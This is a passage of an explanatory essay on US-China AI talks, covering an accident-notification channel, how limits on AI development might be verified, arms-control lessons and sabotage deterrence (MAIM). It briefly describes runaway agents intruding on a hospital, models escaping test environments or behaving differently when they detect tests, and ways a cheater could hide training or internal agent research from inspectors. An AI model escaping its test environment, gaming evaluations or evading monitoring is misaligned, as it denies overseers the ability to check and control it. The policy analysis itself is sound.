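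The hospital would also want to know which software flaw let the agent in. American hospitals may use the same software, so describing the flaw to Chinese officials could help Chinese hackers attack them. American staff could instead give the hospital a way to block the agent and have the software's maker release a fix to everyone at once. This would protect American hospitals but may leave the Chengdu hospital exposed for longer.

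Even a prompt notice doesn't prove that the intrusion was an accident. A government could attack a hospital on purpose and then blame a runaway agent. Beijing would have more reason to believe a notice that arrived early, contained enough detail to stop the damage and matched what its own investigators had found. A history of honest notices about small accidents would also help, which is a reason to start with a low threshold for giving notice.

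### Why they agreed on accidents but not on speed

If a country reports its accidents and its rival doesn't, it suffers some embarrassment but gives up none of its lead. It also benefits, because its rival is less likely to mistake the next accident for an attack. Notification therefore needs much less trust than a stag hunt does. By contrast, if American companies stopped for six months and Chinese companies carried on, America could lose most or all of its lead.

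Human control over nuclear weapons is also easy to promise, since no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war without permission. The broader military understanding is separate from competition only for large decisions, although Bessent says the two have nothing to do with each other. In a drone battle, a side that waits for a person to approve each shot may lose to one that doesn't. The understanding restricts neither army much as long as "major" stays vague, and a strict definition would be much harder to agree on.

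A limit on the speed of AI development would favor the United States, because if both countries stopped, it would keep its lead. China would probably want something in return, such as more chips, which were deliberately left out of the September talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept second place. He thinks September's limited results may be near the most the relationship can support now.

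In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, says arms control is the wrong model for AI at this stage because the two governments view the risks differently and there is a lack of data. He suggests working on standards and guidelines instead.

Lee notes that the talks could still weaken a common argument against pacing, that America can't slow down because China never will. I think they weaken it only slightly. A country that agrees to report accidents shows that it fears them, and two countries need some shared fear before they will limit anything. But a country can fear accidents and still want to win the race, as the United States does.

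### Would talking help China?

Senators disagreed about the talks when they were first proposed in May, but not along party lines. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the administration's approach because he thought America and China needed some agreement on the parameters. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to it but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and told Semafor that talks would probably involve intellectual property theft.

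His worry is reasonable, but how much the talks could expose depends on the topic. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wants American and Chinese experts to compare ways of building test environments that models can't escape, and of testing models that behave differently when they detect a test. A better test environment makes a model safer to study without making it more capable. Describing a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons is riskier, because the questions may reveal what a terrorist needs to know. Officials could share the first kind of method and keep the second secret. They also needn't share the models themselves, and Anthropic has already refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos.

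America has not so far hesitated to tighten its chip controls while negotiating with China, although other sceptics might say that it would and that talks therefore give Beijing time. The Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and Xi met him anyway. A future administration might still delay a new rule to protect the talks. China could also gain time if Congress decided that a dialogue made its own safety laws unnecessary, although American companies would gain the same freedom.

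Supporters reply that rivals need a channel most when relations are bad, because each is then most likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful in such periods. But China has declined to use other channels at such times. It cancelled several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. When America shot down a Chinese balloon the following February, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

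The reply is a good argument for having a channel, but it doesn't show that anyone would answer. Technical staff who exchange routine notices every month may be more likely to keep talking than ministers who call only in a crisis. Chan says approval from the top also matters in China, because it tells everyone below that they may take part. Leaders can withdraw that approval just as quickly, particularly while the AI dialogue is tied to trade.

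Recent military talks are a better sign. In September the two governments promised to speed up work on crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), and defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss it. The two militaries are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but The Korea Times reports that disagreements among American officials have slowed progress.

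### What would show that more is possible

Sheehan and Chan hoped the November round would make the dialogue regular and give the two governments a way to discuss fast-moving incidents. Chan suggested beginning with "selective sharing", with each side offering limited information about worrying incidents, including ones already in the news. That would be useful practice, but it would be little evidence of whether the two countries could agree on anything harder, because each side would give up almost nothing.

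The Miami summit offers an easy way to test the military understanding. If both governments published the same sentence about human control of military operations, that would confirm that China had agreed to what Bessent described. A definition of "major" would be more useful, because it would rule out something that one of the armies might otherwise do.

A rule about what developers must do before release would be even better evidence. Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed this as the dialogue's next subject in an opinion piece for Caixin. For example, each government could require its own companies to test whether each frontier model can break out of its test environment, and to withhold any model that can until they have fixed the problem. Neither country would need to see the other's models, and both would accept the same delay of a few weeks before some releases.

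Such a rule would be the first agreement between the two countries to slow both of them down. It would also give each government a reason to cheat, which the promises made so far hardly do.

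## Could a limit on AI development be verified and enforced?

If two rivals agree to slow down, each can gain by carrying on in secret, so each needs a way to catch the other. With today's methods, inspectors could probably detect a very large secret training run. They would find it much harder to tell whether a company was using an existing model to build the next one, which Amodei's waiting periods are meant to restrict.

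Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four questions:

- Did the developer really do the computing it declared?
- Did that computing follow the rules?
- Did its known data centres also do something it didn't declare?
- Does it have data centres that nobody knows about?

Inspectors can answer three of the questions perfectly and the system can still fail, because a cheat will look for the one they are worst at answering.

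### What works today and what needs development

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to answer all four questions, three based on technology and three on people. Satellite images, power records and inspections can support these methods.

| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from factory to data centre | Who has enough chips to break a limit | Possible now for new chips | Many existing chips have no known owner |
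| Satellite images and power records | Large data centres | In use now | Small or well-hidden sites |
| On-site inspections | Which chips are present, and what staff are doing | Possible now, with permission | Inspectors may learn secrets |
| Security features inside chips | What each chip computed | Limited versions exist | Hackers have often broken such features |
| Monitors attached to chips | Whether data traffic and power use match the declared work | Needs development | Small violations disappear in measurement error |
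| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Almost any violation | In use now | A small, loyal group can keep a secret |

Chips are relatively easy to track because few companies can make the best ones. TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Inspectors at those companies could follow each new chip to its destination. They would also need access to the Chinese factories that make Huawei's chips.

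Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Business Today's *Nvidia chip roweffect?* reported that in November 2026 Trump ordered his third crackdown of the year on companies suspected of illegally transferring Nvidia chips to China.

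Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In one analysis, a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed every smaller one. A site with 100 chips fits inside a shipping container, and its cooling equipment looks like ordinary air conditioning from above.

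A government that tried to hide a data centre might succeed. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that someone could run 100,000 chips under the sea, but only under demanding conditions. Repairs would be much easier in an old mine. No single method would reliably find such a site, but the people who built and supplied it might reveal it.

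Inspections need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as usable now, but they take a lot of labour and don't provide continuous monitoring. Counting chips doesn't show what the chips are doing, so inspectors also need records of the computations.

### Checking the records

A chip could sign a tamper-resistant record of everything it runs. Chips already have some of the security features this would require, and Britain's AISI has used them in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But researchers have repeatedly broken such features, and a government determined to cheat would have the chips in its own buildings. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing just 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost $120 billion.

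Inspectors could instead attach their own devices to existing chips. Some would record samples of the data passing between machines, and others would measure power use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a whole cluster, so that inspectors don't have to trust the chips inside it. This method can't detect a cluster the inspectors don't know about.

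Inspectors could then repeat random parts of the declared work to see whether they get the same results. Suppose a developer divides a training run into 10,000 segments and falsifies the records of 300. If inspectors repeat 100 segments chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one with falsified records. However, they need further tests to catch records designed to pass this check.

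Power meters help detect work that the developer left out of its records, but only if the amount of work is large enough. If the measurements are accurate to within 5%, a data centre with 200,000 chips could hide the work of 10,000 chips.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) argues that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted to analyse sensitive records without leaking them.

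Whistleblowers could help sooner. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. With a carefully chosen team of 20, it would be 18%. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people who might report it.

### How long a large training run stays visible

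Suppose a developer secretly trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the threshold in California's law. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the practical rate of an H100, so the run takes 1.25 trillion chip-seconds. To finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the developer needs about 145,000 chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts. At that rate, 145,000 chips use about 190 megawatts, or a little over 200 if cooling adds a tenth. That is 20 times the size at which satellites reliably find data centres. The developer could avoid the public grid by generating its own power, as the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much, but it would then also have to hide the power station.

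But better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for the same result. The table uses the estimate cited by Scher and colleagues that it falls by two-thirds each year:

| When the developer trains an equally capable model | Chips needed for 100 days | Power, including cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 145,000 | 207 megawatts |
| In one year | 48,000 | 69 megawatts |
| In two years | 16,000 | 23 megawatts |
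| In three years | 5,400 | 8 megawatts |

In less than three years, the run could fit in a data centre that satellites might miss. A cheat willing to wait longer for results could hide it sooner. A 10-megawatt site with 7,000 chips would take nearly six years to complete the run today, but only about 230 days two years from now. More efficient chips would reduce the size of the site further.

By then, the best openly developed models would probably be much more capable than this one, unless an agreement had held them back. Baker and colleagues think verification can give people time to prepare defences before a given capability spreads, but can't contain it forever. That delay might be enough for the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, but the eventual spread is a serious problem for a halt lasting decades, like the one in the MIRI treaty draft.

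### Why internal use is harder to check

A company could break Amodei's proposed waiting rule without building a new data centre or doing a large training run. If it has 100,000 chips answering customers' questions, it could quietly assign 2,000 of them to AI agents that design experiments. An outsider measuring the chips' power use would see almost no difference.

Some monitoring methods can show whether chips are training a model or running one, but that doesn't help much with agents doing AI research, because they are also models being run. Inspectors would have to know what an agent was working on and whether that work counted as exempt safety research.

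A finished model is also much easier to hide than the data centre that trained it. If a model has a trillion parameters and each takes one byte, it fits on a one-terabyte drive. A company could run a copy on a small cluster elsewhere. Baker and colleagues limit their main proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so smaller projects could escape many of their checks.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes what it calls whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They could read code, staff messages and records of computing jobs, but not change them. They would investigate the largest jobs and could limit how long AI agents worked without supervision.

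Limits on how many chips run internal agents, or on how many hours an agent works alone, would be easier to check than a rule about the purpose of research. An inspector can count chips and hours without deciding whether each experiment makes AI safer or more capable. But such limits would also slow some safety research.

The greatest difficulty is protecting companies' secrets. AI Frontiers argues that inspections would do companies little harm because spies can already steal their methods, but an inspector could read every day what a spy has to find and get out without being caught. American companies would also have more to lose, since they are ahead. Even METR's embedded evaluators generally can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models, so Anthropic would presumably be less willing to show it to officials from Beijing.

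Whole-lab inspection is therefore more promising under a national law, with American inspectors checking American companies. Between the two countries, it would require either unusual trust or a shared fear much stronger than the one behind the incident channel.

### What arms control shows

In May 1972, during the Vietnam War, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I agreements, one of which froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. Each side counted the other's launchers by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them. Hostile governments can therefore accept a limit without trusting each other, if each can check the other's compliance from outside its territory.

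However, SALT I didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries fitted more warheads to their missiles, so their arsenals grew more powerful under the agreed limit. A limit on chips could fail in the same way, because better algorithms let each chip do more.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned an entire class of weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments got their first detailed account of the programme from a scientist who defected in 1989, and in 1992 Russia's president admitted that it existed.

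The Soviet programme is a bad sign for any AI agreement without inspections, and for one that relies too heavily on whistleblowers. It employed tens of thousands of people, and it still took well over a decade for a senior insider to expose it. The earlier calculation assumed that each person decides independently whether to report a violation, but in a police state the same fear can keep everyone quiet.

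The hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963 was a much smaller step. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, important messages had taken hours to arrive. The hotline didn't limit either country's weapons, so it needed no verification. The AI incident channel likewise sets no limits that would need verification. It wasn't yet working by mid-November 2026, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

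Still, an agreement on communication can come shortly before a real limit. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could detect those tests from outside, but they left most underground tests legal, largely because they couldn't agree on inspections. AI negotiators might similarly start by limiting the largest training runs and leave internal use for later, though internal use may be more urgent.

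The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in several ways:

- A missile has one main use, while the same chip can treat a patient's data, answer a customer or train a dangerous model.
- Nobody can copy a missile onto a drive.
- The plutonium needed for a bomb didn't fall by two-thirds every year.
- Governments owned the missiles, but private companies own most frontier AI and regard its details as trade secrets.

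Time may be the most important difference. American and Soviet inspectors eventually visited each other's missile bases, but the first treaty to allow this was signed in 1987, 15 years after SALT I. If Amodei is right about how quickly AI is advancing, America and China don't have 15 years to build up to inspections.

### Punishing a violation

Catching a cheat helps only if the response makes cheating unattractive. If the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then investigating more closely or temporarily pausing the suspicious chips. For a serious violation, countries could impose sanctions, cut off chip sales or abandon their own limits.

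Chips could enforce some rules automatically. Manufacturers could design them to slow down unless they regularly received a digital licence, which inspectors would withhold from a country that broke the rules. This would work even in a hidden data centre. But whoever issued the licences could use them to cripple a rival's economy, so China is unlikely to accept chips that Washington can switch off. Requiring both countries to agree before a licence is withheld would reduce that danger, but it would also let a country that broke the rules block the penalty.

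### Deterrence by sabotage

In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a harsher kind of enforcement. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers don't attack because each knows the other could destroy it in return.

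Under MAIM, a country that saw a rival trying to dominate the world with AI would sabotage the project. It might first secretly spoil a training run, then openly attack the data centre's computers, and bomb the site only if nothing else worked. If every country expected this response, none would have much reason to try for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

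The more a country values winning, the more reliable the threat of sabotage has to be. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a company got 5 from racing alone and 4 from mutual restraint. Suppose the players are countries and successful sabotage reduces the 5 to 0. Restraint is then better if the chance of successful sabotage is above 20%. If a country values winning alone at 20 instead of 5, that chance must be above 80%.

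Critics doubt that a limit on AI development could be verified and enforced. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage rival projects. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments will find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM assumes. Governments that rely on spotting new data centres may miss a better algorithm or a group of agents improving one another on existing chips. They may also attack a project that was never close to superintelligence.

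Another problem is deciding when to attack. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is a clear red line, but AI has no obvious equivalent. Suppose China threatened to sabotage any American company whose AI was speeding up the creation of its own successors. Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki already give different accounts of how much this is happening, so Chinese intelligence could easily misjudge whether a company had crossed the line.

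MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also questions whether sabotage would stop a project. A developer could repair its computers or restart from a saved copy of the model. Sabotage might delay the project by a few months, and the developer would be better prepared the next time.

The risk of war grows as developers improve their defences against hacking. If data centres became very hard to hack, countries could enforce MAIM only with missiles, which *Against racing to AGI* warns would be dangerously unstable. Either country could also mistake a runaway agent for sabotage, as in the hospital example.

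*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, assesses the proposal. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published by AI Frontiers, reports their objection that threatening sabotage is unilateral and coercive. It replies that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive, so stopping one is self-defence, and that governments' ideas of acceptable behaviour will change once they understand the danger.

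That reply may answer the moral objection, but it doesn't help a government tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary research project. MAIM needs much of the same information as a treaty but has no inspectors who could provide it. The threat of sabotage also gives countries a reason to hide their data centres or put them underground, which would make a later treaty harder to verify. Sabotage is more plausible as a last resort against a country caught breaking an agreement than as a substitute for an agreement.

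### A demonstration that would settle the question

Researchers could test verification by having one team try to cheat and another try to catch it. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed some of what they would need, including test hardware, prizes and a fully verifiable data centre. A convincing test would include several kinds of cheating:

- falsifying the records of a declared training run
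- hiding a forbidden run among customers' work in a known data centre
- using a new model for capability research during its waiting period
- running a concealed 10-to-20-megawatt data centre that analysts must find from outside

The inspectors shouldn't know which trials involve cheating. If they caught 40 out of 40 attempts at cheating, researchers could be about 95% confident that they would miss fewer than 8% of similar ones. The inspectors would also have to catch each violation early enough for a government to respond. Discovering a 100-day training run on day 110 would be too late if the developer were already using the model.

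False alarms matter as well. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres larger than 10 megawatts worldwide. If inspectors wrongly accused 1% of these each month, governments would receive about five false accusations a month and would soon stop taking them seriously. A third team should try to steal the developer's secrets through the monitoring equipment, since neither country will install devices that help the other spy.

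American and Chinese experts would both need to test the verification system by trying to defeat it, because their own governments would have to trust it. If inspectors in these tests caught the secret training runs but missed the forbidden internal research, the two countries would have good grounds to limit large training runs, but not yet to rely on each other's waiting periods.
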